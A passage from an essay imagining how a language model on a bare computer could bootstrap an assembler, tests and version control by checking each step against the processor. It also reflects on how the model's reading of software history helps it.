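After running them, the model would read the register, which should contain 12. If the model had recalled one of the numbers incorrectly, the register would probably contain something else or the processor would stop. The model can check this step against the processor itself, which behaves the same way whatever the model predicts.

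Next the model could *write an assembler*, a program that turns a readable line such as `addi a0, a0, 7` into `00750513`. It would have to write the first version in raw numbers, and could check that version's output against the instructions it had already tried. It could then rewrite the assembler in its own readable language, have the first version translate it, and have the resulting program translate the same text. The two translations should be identical. Comparing them would expose many mistakes, but not a wrong number for an instruction that the assembler itself never uses. The model would have to run that instruction to check it.

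To *write a test*, the model needs to know the right answer in advance, and mathematics can supply many such answers. The model could check a multiplication routine against repeated addition, or check that a sorting routine's output is in order and contains the same items as the input. To check the test, it could break the routine on purpose and see whether the test fails. The model could still misunderstand sorting and make the same error in both the routine and the test, though for sorting that isn't very likely.

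The model could start a *record of changes* by saving numbered copies of the program in a spare part of memory. It could compare each copy with the original, number by number, then restore an old copy and confirm that it gives the same test results as before. It wouldn't need branches while it worked alone. If the computer loses its memory when the power goes off, the model would also need a program to write copies to disk, which it could test by restarting the computer and reading a copy back.

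With these three tools, the model could write larger programs, including a better language and something like a shell. It could still see what its programs did by running them. But it would have to ask the shop's owner how a discount code should affect free shipping, because nothing on the machine could settle that.

A model on the bare machine would start with a big advantage, because it has read about assemblers, tests and version control. It would have none of these tools at run time, but they would still be part of the history it learned from. If assemblers had never been invented, a model could still run the same two instructions and read the same 12, but it would have to come up with the idea of an assembler itself. People did that in the late 1940s, when they already had calculations they wanted done and could work out some of the answers by hand.
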